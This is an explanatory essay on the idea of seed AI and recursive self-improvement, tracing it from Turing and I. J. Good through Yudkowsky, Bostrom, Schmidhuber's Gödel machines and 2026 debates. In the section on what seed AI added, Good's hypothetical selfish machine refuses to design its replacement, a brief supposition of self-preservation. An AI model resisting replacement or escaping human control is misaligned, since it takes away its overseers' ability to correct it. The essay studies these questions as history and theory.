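# Seed AI: the idea of a program that rewrites itself, and how AI is built today

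## What is a seed AI, and where did the idea come from?

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to find the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, named the idea in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky (1999), in a mailing-list post headed *Re: AI*, defined a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code, and is capable of rewriting that source code", and that can also rewrite its own architecture. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to do so again. It stops when it has got all it can out of the available hardware, or when it is intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", his phrase for nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He presumably included the second stopping point because a machine with that power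 could make its own hardware.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave a shorter definition of a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each gain in ability helps to produce the next. The 1999 definition describes what a finished system can do, but this one describes what its builders intend, so a program could be a seed AI for years before it improved anything. Yudkowsky meant the definition to allow this. He warned that building a seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, the ability to reason about any subject rather than one task. Rewriting itself helps a program only once it has some intelligence to do it with, and the strong effects come later still.

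Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do, and a compiler is a program that translates it into instructions for the chip. A system's architecture is its overall plan, meaning which parts it has and how they pass information to one another. A programmer can speed up one part without changing the architecture.

Most AI today gets its abilities differently. Engineers write a program that sets up a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetical units, and then they train it. During training, the program runs the network on enormous numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that link the units, called weights, so that the next answer is slightly better. The weights hold what the network has learned. No programmer writes them, and nobody can read them the way one reads code. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a system.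 An experiment in this field usually means changing one thing about the design or the training, running the result and measuring whether it does better, which can take a great deal of compute on a large network. Neither of Yudkowsky's definitions mentions weights, and compute appears only as a limit at which the process stops.

### Turing's child and Good's successor

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish one in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. So he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He noted that these carry very little information, so the teacher would also need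 a language for giving the machine orders.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponded to heredity, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

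In this scheme the child machine learns, but a human redesigns it. Turing also asked how a machine's rules of operation could change at all. He answered that the rules governing how the machine reacts stay fixed, and learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. (Strictly, this is also true of a program that rewrites itself, since the chip's instruction set stays the same, but far more of the machine can then change.) He also wondered whether a machine could be "supercritical", like an atomic pile above a certain size, so that one idea fed into it would set off a growing train of others. He left the question open and never connected it to machines designing machines.

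I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made that connection. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture about early neural networks, he defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. The method of making those changes is itself a procedure, which he labelled type II, and a system can also learn by improving that procedure, "and so on". He concluded that once somebody has a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows.

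Three years later, Good (1962) outlined a rough plan in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching a baby's level would be mostly a matter of money, and reaching a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978, "for what it is worth".

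People still quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement from an instructor who treated it much like a child, as Turing had proposed.

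### What seed AI added

Good's machine designs a successor after it has matched or passed its makers. Yudkowsky proposed a single program that improves itself and starts doing so earlier. In the 2002 paper he imagined a mind whose parts are primitive and awkward but already work together, so that its further construction can draw on whatever intelligence the whole shows, "however small". Human programmers would do nearly all the work at first, and the program would take over more of it as it improved, including the job Turing gave to the experimenter of tracing a weakness and thinking of a cure.

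Good had allowed for self-improvement, but only to get around the problem that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, by becoming larger or, as he put it in 1965, by acquiring new equipment. This kind of improvement meant adding hardware and hardly involved changing source code.

Yudkowsky also stressed the difference between deliberate design and evolution. His 1999 definition was a reply to a correspondent, Rob Harris, who had likened seed AI to the evolution of life. The 2002 paper describes evolution as trial and error without intelligence. Mutations are random and selection tests only the whole organism, so evolution almost never finds two changes that are harmful separately and useful together. Human programmers make such coordinated changes every day, and a seed AI would be able to make them to itself.

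Yudkowsky claimed the term as his own in the 1999 post, but much of the concept is older. Sceptics who think he gets too much credit for the theory tend to quote Good's 1965 passage, and they have a point. Good's 1962 recipe, with its machine that has learned its own construction, already contains most of the self-improvement loop. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter on the intelligence explosion written at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, listed earlier discussions by Turing, Good, John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. A program that altered its own rules also existed by the early 1980s: Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which Yudkowsky admired and thought the field had wrongly abandoned. His original contribution seems to be the proposal to build a general mind this way from the start, as an engineering method.

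### From a mailing list to a book

The term grew out of an argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humans past their biological limits. For two weeks in September 1998, members argued about Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains part of the exchange, including replies from Vinge. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropian movement, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines.

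Yudkowsky, then eighteen, thought this the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing the principles that would govern an AI's development and realised that the list needed its own page. On 7 September he announced a half-finished, 210-kilobyte draft in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). One of the draft's joking alternative titles was *The Art of Seed AIs*. About an hour later he posted a companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), and then extracts from it that answered More directly.

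In his reply to More, *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that the program would stall when it had to understand its own architecture, then improve sharply and quickly pass human level. He conceded that humans all operate at roughly the same level, which could be a sign of some universal bottleneck. He also admitted that nobody knew how much computing power a seed AI would need. If running a crude one took a hundred times the power of the brain, a program that learned to use that power well would have an enormous surplus to grow into. If a tenth of the brain's power was enough, the program would have no surplus and might stay at human level for years. He put the upper limit on the wait at ten years but gave no calculation for the figure.

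The term soon became associated with Yudkowsky. By June 1999 the list had a thread titled "Eliezer's Seed AI concept", in which Yudkowsky (1999) responded to a question about whether he had started building one. Version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* came out in May 2000, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, his calmer notice for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, defined a seed AI more briefly as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

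In 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit he had co-founded to build such a system, published the next version as *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discussed how to make the resulting mind benevolent. The 2002 paper dropped seed AI from its title and left it to the third and last part, after a long account of the general intelligence that has to come first. Yudkowsky wrote that paper for an edited book that did not appear until 2007, so bibliographies often give the later date.

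### How the term spread, and what replaced it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term to a much wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he introduces seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine and credits Yudkowsky with the term. In Bostrom's reading of Turing, a child machine has a fairly fixed architecture and develops by filling it with content, whereas a seed AI can improve the architecture itself. Early on it might do so mostly by trial and error or with its programmers' help, and later by understanding itself well enough to devise new algorithms. The publisher also used the term in its description of the book, asking whether people could construct a seed AI so as to make an intelligence explosion survivable.

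The definition also changed as others repeated it. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that rewrites its source code "without human intervention" and starts with minimal intelligence, which grows over many iterations. Both details fit poorly with the 2002 paper, in which human programmers dominate the early stages and Yudkowsky says that nobody can rely on bootstrapping from an unintelligent core. The popular picture of a tiny program that becomes intelligent by improving itself comes more from the entry than from Yudkowsky. An editor flagged the entry as out of date because it still described the Singularity Institute as trying to build a seed AI.

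Academic writers were already replacing the term "seed AI." The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) kept it in the title of *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, but in the abstract he defines and classifies recursively self-improving software. By 2026 other terms had almost completely replaced it. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected the terms used in 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to June 2026. Several authors use "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement," but "seed AI" appears only once, under Yudkowsky.

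A June 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic, on how much of its own software its models now write, brought the newer phrase "recursive self-improvement" into general use. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "erupted" on social media afterwards. OpenAI announced that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory named after it. Others, including the policy researcher Miles Brundage, thought the label premature, and the article itself treated real recursive self-improvement as some way beyond agents that write code on an engineer's instructions.

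Part of that disagreement arises because the phrase covers two different things. Cunningham quotes Anthropic's report, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, as defining recursive self-improvement as an AI being able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark, a co-founder of the company, has since called that the "maximalist" version and described a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories themselves become more productive and the gains compound. The maximalist version is roughly Good's machine, since it builds a successor and need not modify itself. The prosaic version has no single self-improving program, and the improvement loop runs through a company, including its engineers and chips. Yudkowsky's term described a program that opens its own source code and edits it, which neither of Clark's versions requires.

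## How was a seed AI supposed to make itself smarter?

A program does not become more intelligent just by editing its own source code. Most random changes to a working program break it, and most of the rest make no difference. So Yudkowsky had to explain why a seed AI's changes would tend to be improvements, and why one improvement would lead to the next. He does so in the third part of the 2002 paper, starting with the evolution of human intelligence.

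### Evolution compared with a programmer

Because evolution proceeds by blind trial and error, Yudkowsky thought it very good at small adjustments and very bad at reorganising anything.

His example was the genetic code. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, which gives 64 possible three-letter words, or codons. These stand for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, plus a stop signal, so many codons are synonyms. A programmer who found this duplication could give some of the spare codons to new amino acids and widen the range of proteins a cell can make. Programmers call this sort of reorganisation refactoring. Evolution cannot easily do it, because redefining one codon alters every protein that uses it, and the organism dies unless millions of other changes happen at the same moment. Biologists do know of some organisms that have redefined a codon, so Yudkowsky's word "impossible"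 was a little strong.

The same contrast also led him to expect that the human mind contains a huge number of well-tuned details inside a fairly poor overall plan, and he thought an intelligent designer could do much better on the plan. Natural selection can sort only a limited amount of variation in each generation, so it has polished the old parts of the mind far more than the new ones. Deliberate reasoning is one of the new parts. By his figures, modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, so the much older machinery underneath has had little time to adapt to it.

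Software that improved other software already existed in 2002, but Yudkowsky thought its improvements were limited. An optimizing compiler rearranges a program's instructions to make it run faster but doesn't change its design. Programmers can also evolve small pieces of code by repeatedly changing them and keeping the versions that do best on a clear measure of success. He thought this went somewhat further, but each change is still a blind guess. Since the goal was to build an intelligent machine, he suggested using the machine's own intelligence to choose the changes.

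At first, a seed AI has very little intelligence to use in improving itself, which Yudkowsky called a chicken-and-egg limit. He expected an early seed AI to understand only small parts of itself, and to improve them only where its programmers had supplied a simple measure of improvement. He still thought this would be useful, because a program, unlike a person, doesn't get bored with tiny adjustments.

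### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's theory centres on a distinction between two kinds of self-improving process, each consisting of an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays about the same while the content grows faster and faster because its parts help one another. His main example is human culture. Knowing some mathematics makes it easier to learn physics, and physics makes it possible to build better instruments, so knowledge has grown exponentially while the brains doing the work have stayed essentially the same. He put human evolution in the same class, with natural selection as the constant improver and genes as the content.

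In Yudkowsky's view, a seed AI would be the first strongly self-improving process, meaning one in which improvements to the thing being worked on directly make the improver more intelligent. This is because the things a seed AI works on include its own mind.

The terms "weak" and "strong" self-improvement do not refer to speed. Culture is weakly self-improving and has grown exponentially. A seed AI would begin as a very poor improver, so Yudkowsky warned that its early progress might be slower than exponential, but he saw no reason why its later progress should be limited to an exponential rate. The distinction shows only that the history of culture is a bad guide to how fast a seed AI would improve, since it could improve more slowly or more quickly than culture has.

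One could dispute whether culture belongs in the weak class. Writing, schooling and computers have all made people better at solving problems, including the problem of inventing more such tools. One could say that the improver here is a person with a library and a laptop, and that this improver has changed enormously since the Stone Age. Yudkowsky (2013) answered a version of this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observing that none of the gains from agriculture, science or computers had let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three.

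That is true, but it matters only if the ability to improve depends mainly on the brain. If it depends mainly on tools and institutions, then civilisation has been improving its own ability to improve for centuries, and its steady growth is good evidence about what a self-improving AI would do. Yudkowsky thought it depends mainly on the brain, in which case the record of civilisation shows very little about a machine that can redesign its brain.

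### How programming skill reaches the rest of the mind

Suppose the programmers of a seed AI write a routine that retrieves its memories, and the AI then rewrites the routine to work faster. The AI has now partly designed one of its own components. If the programmers later improve the AI's general reasoning, the AI can use that better reasoning to improve the routine again. The programmers' work on reasoning then improves memory retrieval as well.

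Yudkowsky called this gradual takeover self-encapsulation. The more of itself the program has rewritten, the more parts it can revise again whenever it becomes more capable. He cautioned that a second round of improvement might not make a third possible, and that as long as the AI has taken over only a few small components, the extra gains will be small compared with the programmers' contributions.

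He also described how a seed AI could use skill in one subject to improve the faculties that produce it. In his scheme, a mind's subsystems, such as memory, give rise to general talents, and talents combined with experience give rise to competence in particular subjects, such as chess or programming. In people, competence mostly feeds back into experience, so a good programmer learns more from each new program. A seed AI could also change its talents by using deliberate reasoning in processes that are automatic in humans, such as deciding what the core of a new concept should be. With more skill, it could rewrite the subsystems. Each deeper level takes more intelligence to change.

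Unlike getting better at chess, getting better at programming could improve the machinery behind everything else a mind does. Yudkowsky compared abilities like programming to the central squares of a chessboard.

Yudkowsky proposed making the AI unusually good at programming by giving it a sense for code. People recognize a chair immediately because the visual system turns raw light into edges, surfaces and objects before conscious reasoning begins, but they have no equivalent sense for source code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter with no visual cortex, working one dot at a time, and thought this was why programs break so easily. If the AI's builders learned how to construct senses in general, they could build one for code. The AI would first perceive a simplified teaching language, then the languages used inside its own mind, then the language of its source code,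 and finally the instructions that run on the chip. With this "codic" sense, it might surpass human programmers at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence.

Yudkowsky listed other advantages that would speed up the loop once it was running. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip carries out billions of steps one after another, so simple trains of thought could run far faster than a person's. An AI could also move onto more hardware. He calculated that the front part of the brain, adjusted for body size, grew roughly sixfold in the five million years between the ape-like *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computing power per dollar was then doubling every eighteen months, and at that rate an AI project would get the same increase in 3.9 years. He conceded that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, and the comparison does not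 show how much six times as much hardware would help.

### When the loop dies out

Compilers have been able to improve themselves for decades. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so they can run an optimizing compiler on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. The faster compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one, so running it on the same source code produces an identical copy of itself, with no further gain.

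The improvement did not make the compiler better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky wrote that such a program has a fixed set of routines, which are "used up" once it has applied them everywhere. He compared a program that keeps improving itself to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first matters less than whether each is close enough to knock over the next.

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements that the program would not otherwise have found. One improvement by a programmer then leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. The total is

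1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1. For the compiler, *k* is zero and the total is 1. With *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, with *k* = 0.8 it is 5, and with *k* = 0.99 it is 100. In all these cases the program eventually runs out of ideas and waits for its programmers. Self-improvement multiplies their work without replacing it. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

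Yudkowsky compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, as Turing had in 1950 when he asked about a "supercritical" mind. He made the comparison in 2008 blog posts, while arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange as a book. The fullest version of the comparison is in the 2013 paper. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Physicists also use the letter *k* for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to.

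In December 1942 Enrico Fermi started the first such reaction to sustain itself, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. His team had pushed rods coated in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile to hold *k* down. They drew out the last rod six inches at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value, just as a seed AI with *k* below 1 would improve and then level off after each contribution from its programmers. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

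The reaction was slow enough to control because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of the fragments. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which appear at once, *k* was 0.9946. If the prompt figure had been 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applied this to AI, where the delay is the time before one improvement helps produce another. A program may be able to rewrite a routine and use it the same day, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. Two AIs with the same *k* could therefore improve at very different speeds.

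He said he meant the reactor only as a simple process to introduce a complicated one, and the two differ in at least one important way. An intelligent program that runs into an obstacle can look for a way around it, so its *k* depends partly on what it does, whereas uranium does not push the cadmium rod back out. For that reason, he thought economics, which studies agents seeking the best return on an investment, was a better guide than physics.

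The value of *k* can also change from round to round. Suppose a program's first improvement triggers 2 others on average, each of those triggers 1, and the number keeps halving every round because the easy improvements go first. The first two rounds would look like the start of an explosion, but the rounds contain 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0.25 improvements and then almost nothing, about 6.3 in all.

Yudkowsky set out three positions on what the figure would turn out to be.

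- **A fizzle, with *k* below 1.** In many problems known to computer science, each equal gain in performance costs several times as much computing as the one before. If so, the gain from an amount of work *w* grows only as its logarithm, and feeding the gain back in adds almost nothing. Starting with 1,000 units of work (and natural logarithms), the successive gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.
- **Slow combustion, with *k* slightly above 1.** Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. The world economy has grown more or less exponentially for decades by reinvesting its discoveries, and no single AI is likely to matter much beside billions of people doing the same. AI would speed growth up gradually.
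- **An explosion, with prompt *k* well above 1.** This was his own view. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not face the steeply rising costs that the fizzle requires.

He called this last piece of evidence "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, though he thought a more careful analysis came to about the same result. Brains may also have been easy for evolution to improve for reasons that do not apply to software, such as starting from an animal brain that had already evolved for hundreds of millions of years. The evidence for the fizzle has a similar gap, since a researcher who cannot solve a hard problem exactly can often make do with solving an easier one.

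In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, whether from its builders, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is low when many easy improvements remain.

How intelligence grows depends on how the two parts of the ratio change. Suppose the system does most of the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, growth is proportional to *I*², and the formula reaches infinity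 in a finite time, so it must stop describing a real system before then. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could drop suddenly if, for example, a project lacked only one key insight.

This states the disagreement clearly but does not settle it, because intelligence has no agreed unit and recalcitrance can be measured only by seeing how much progress a given effort produces. Economists have since tried to estimate something similar for AI software from data. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that people did not understand the subject well enough for a calculation like Fermi's, and that they could hope at most to learn which side of the threshold a self-improving AI would fall on.

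### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

The arithmetic above holds only if the changes are improvements. A program that makes a bad change to its own judgment may then be unable to tell that the change was bad. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this problem in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

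The machine starts with two pieces of software that share its running time. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The programmer also supplies axioms, which are statements the machine may take as true. They describe what each instruction does to the hardware and how long it takes, how the environment may behave, and what counts as a reward. They also include the complete text of the starting program. With these axioms the machine can prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

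Its goal is to get the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

Here *t* is the present moment, *T* is the end of the machine's life, *r* is the reward at each step, and E is the average over everything that might happen, given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. Thinking uses up steps, so the formula already accounts for the time the machine spends searching.

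The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, along with a proof that running this program now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. As soon as it finds both, the machine runs the program. The new code can differ completely from the old, and can even lack a proof searcher.

A machine that accepts the first improvement it finds could easily miss a better one. Schmidhuber proved that the Gödel machine's rewrites are, in a sense he called globally optimal, free of this problem, provided that its axioms are consistent. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes any better rewrite it might find later.

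"Optimal" here means optimal for a machine with those axioms and that search method. A Gödel machine with weak axioms might never prove anything useful about itself, in which case it would run its original software forever and the theorem would still hold.

The practical problem is that the search can take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time set by a probability fixed in advance, with longer programs getting less. The searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the steps the right program would take to find the proof. Computer scientists often ignore such constants, but this one is roughly 1 divided by the program's probability. For a program of twenty instructions, each chosen from ten, that is about 10 to the power of 20. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take about three thousand years, even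 if the right program needed only one step to find the proof. The machine may find an easier proof first and use it to speed up its own searcher, as Schmidhuber hoped. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

His examples show the range of changes that "rewriting itself" might include. The program could change how it divides its time between acting and searching. It could replace its axioms with more convenient ones derived from them. It could change its goal, but only if the new goal scored better by the old goal's standard. Given a hundred-year lifetime and a hard problem, it might prove that it should spend the first ten years building faster hardware. And if the environment rewarded it for pressing one lever as fast as possible forever, it might delete most of its intelligence because using it would waste time.

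Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must skip improvements it cannot prove, because by Gödel's theorem any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He thought this was no reason to worry, since humans cannot prove them either. But people often adopt improvements without proof, by trying them and keeping what works. His framework can handle uncertain results if the axioms describe the uncertainty well enough to calculate with, but for most real problems nobody knows how to write such axioms. A Gödel machine is a seed AI that never makes a mistake but may never change itself. Nobody knows what *k* would be for such a machine.

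### Trusting a successor

A program that is about to replace itself has to judge its replacement by something general, such as the way the new program reasons. It cannot work out every decision the new program will make, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the new program.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to state this formally and ran into an obstacle. They imagined an agent that approves building a very similar agent with the same goals, which can then approve another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action will achieve its goal.

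Now suppose that the agent considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs. To conclude that the successor's actions will achieve the goal, it must also prove that whatever these axioms prove is true. The mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a set of axioms can prove "if P can be proved from these axioms, then P is true", it can also prove P. Axioms that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove false ones such as 0 = 1, which would make them worthless. So a consistent agent of this kind cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

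A seed AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger set of axioms can sometimes prove that a weaker set is reliable. That successor could then approve only one with still weaker axioms, so each new version would have less power to reason than the one before it.

Löb's obstacle is more serious than the limit Schmidhuber had already accepted, which is that some good rewrites have no proof. It blocks the most ordinary case, in which the successor is the same agent with a faster search. Schmidhuber thought it could be easy for a Gödel machine to prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher was worth the small overhead. This is arguably harder than he thought, because finding proofs sooner is useful only if the things proved are true, and the machine cannot prove that in general. Limits on memory and time do not remove the difficulty, since a version of Löb's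 theorem also holds for provers with limited resources.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by logical proof, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They left open what rule an agent that reasons with probabilities should follow.

Much of the later progress concerns agents of that second kind. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. An agent that is 99% confident in its successor's judgment has not claimed that the successor is always right, so the contradiction does not arise. This removes the obstacle but does not prove that such an agent would approve a successor like itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that it would, under certain conditions.

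Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its entire course of behaviour at once. The result holds in a "fair" world, where rewards depend on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. Anything the agent could achieve by modifying itself, it could also achieve by behaving that way in the first place, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this proof unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later version of itself.

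An agent that makes its decisions one at a time does have to, and this can get it into trouble. In one example, someone offers an agent a red and a green button twice and erases its memory in between. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it would have done better to modify itself into an agent that plans both choices together. The second proof assumes that such cases don't arise. The paper acknowledges that the agent then trusts itself because of a bold assumption that its own decisions are good.

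These agents have unlimited time to work out the best action, so they have nothing to gain from better algorithms, and the theorems show that they would not modify themselves. A seed AI modifies itself because it cannot work everything out. Nobody seems to have a satisfactory proof for the case in which a limited program approves a more capable one that it cannot fully predict. A program could also do without proof and rely on test results, as human engineers do.

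### The record of failure, and the intelligent core

While theorists worried about whether a self-improving program could trust itself, many AI researchers doubted that one would get far enough for the question to matter. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) described this scepticism, known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The sceptics claimed that no machine could go on improving itself without limit, and cited half a century of attempts as evidence. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, had listed self-improvement as one of seven topics. Since then, researchers had built programs that learned from experience but only within an area defined in advance, and more general programs that learned only when somebody programmed the new knowledge in. All of them eventually stopped improving, so in the arithmetic above, every known program had *k* below 1.

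J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, gave two supporting arguments. The first is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it, so the loop clearly cannot start at some levels of intelligence. The second is that any learner needs some built-in bias about what to expect. A strong bias makes it learn quickly but only about certain things, and a weak one makes it too slow for sizable problems.

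Hall himself disagreed with the objection, though people often cite the paper for it. He thought the sceptics had generalised from brains and programs that were too simple. His counterexample was science. Individual scientists get old, have limited memory and tend to become stuck in a particular way of thinking, but the scientific community has no obvious ceiling, because its members have different biases and some of them will be right. He reasoned that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can build a community of such machines, which could improve itself without limit.

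Hall pointed out that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to build its superior, so human-level AI would not be enough to guarantee an explosion. Speed would not guarantee one either, because an AI of average ability running a thousand times faster might just get a lot of ordinary work done. He guessed that the self-improvement loop needed many minds at the level of research scientists, which he put at an IQ of about 140. He concluded that any takeoff would be slower than Yudkowsky's circle feared. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, a forecast that now looks wrong.

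Yudkowsky had already answered the sceptics in 2002, when he warned against relying on an unintelligent core. He expected a program without much general intelligence to stay stuck at the level of an optimizing compiler, so his theory predicts the failures that Hall lists. He thought bootstrapping might work from an intelligent core, a mind that people would first have to build by other means.

This reply is consistent, but almost no evidence could count against the idea. Whenever a self-improving program stalls, a defender can say that its core was not intelligent enough. Testing the claim would require knowing how much intelligence is enough, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement begins. He even allowed that it might not require general intelligence, since evolution had managed without any. The stages, or epochs, by which he proposed to measure a seed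 AI's progress stop just short of open-ended self-improvement.

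## What milestones were set for a seed AI, and what became of the plan?

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) laid out a fourteen-stage schedule for building a seed AI, three years before Yudkowsky drew up his epochs. The target date was 2010, though he added that 2005 would be preferable. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He planned backwards from the finished AI, asking what would have to exist before it.

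He described 2010 as a deadline and warned that it was not the most likely date. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a superhuman mind to exist in time to prevent that. In a 1996 essay, included in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he had calculated a later date, 2021, mainly by projecting the growth of computer hardware.

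### A programming language, then a mind

The first stage was Flare, a programming language that existed only in Yudkowsky's notes. It would store every program as XML, a text format that puts a labelled tag around each piece of information. XML is easy to add to, so a programmer or another program could attach a remark to any part of the code, such as what a particular step is for. Yudkowsky argued that people think by noting odd facts about things, and that a language that allowed this would be closer to human thought. He also thought a seed AI would need such remarks to understand and improve the code.

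Yudkowsky planned Aicore alongside Flare, as a reasoning framework that other developers could build on. A developer who wanted an AI to handle a company's cash flow would write a "domdule" (domain module) that let the AI represent the figures and notice simple facts about them, while Aicore supplied general skills such as planning. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies elsewhere could then, with a little practice, look for them in the accounts. He did not expect the first version, which he nicknamed Chrystalyn, to be intelligent. Programmers would write most of its functions by hand.

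The work was too much for one team, so he needed a reason for thousands of strangers to join. He called replacing human experts AI's great failed promise and proposed a less exciting product, AI that makes software cheaper to write. It would start as an intelligent debugger and later become part of the programming language. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of US capital spending, so a large saving there could pay for an AI industry. The product also served his larger aim, because an AI that understands other people's code is partway to understanding its own.

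That forecast has held up better than the rest of the plan. Programmers did become some of the first heavy users of AI, but it took about twenty years, and the tools were neural networks that companies had trained on existing code.

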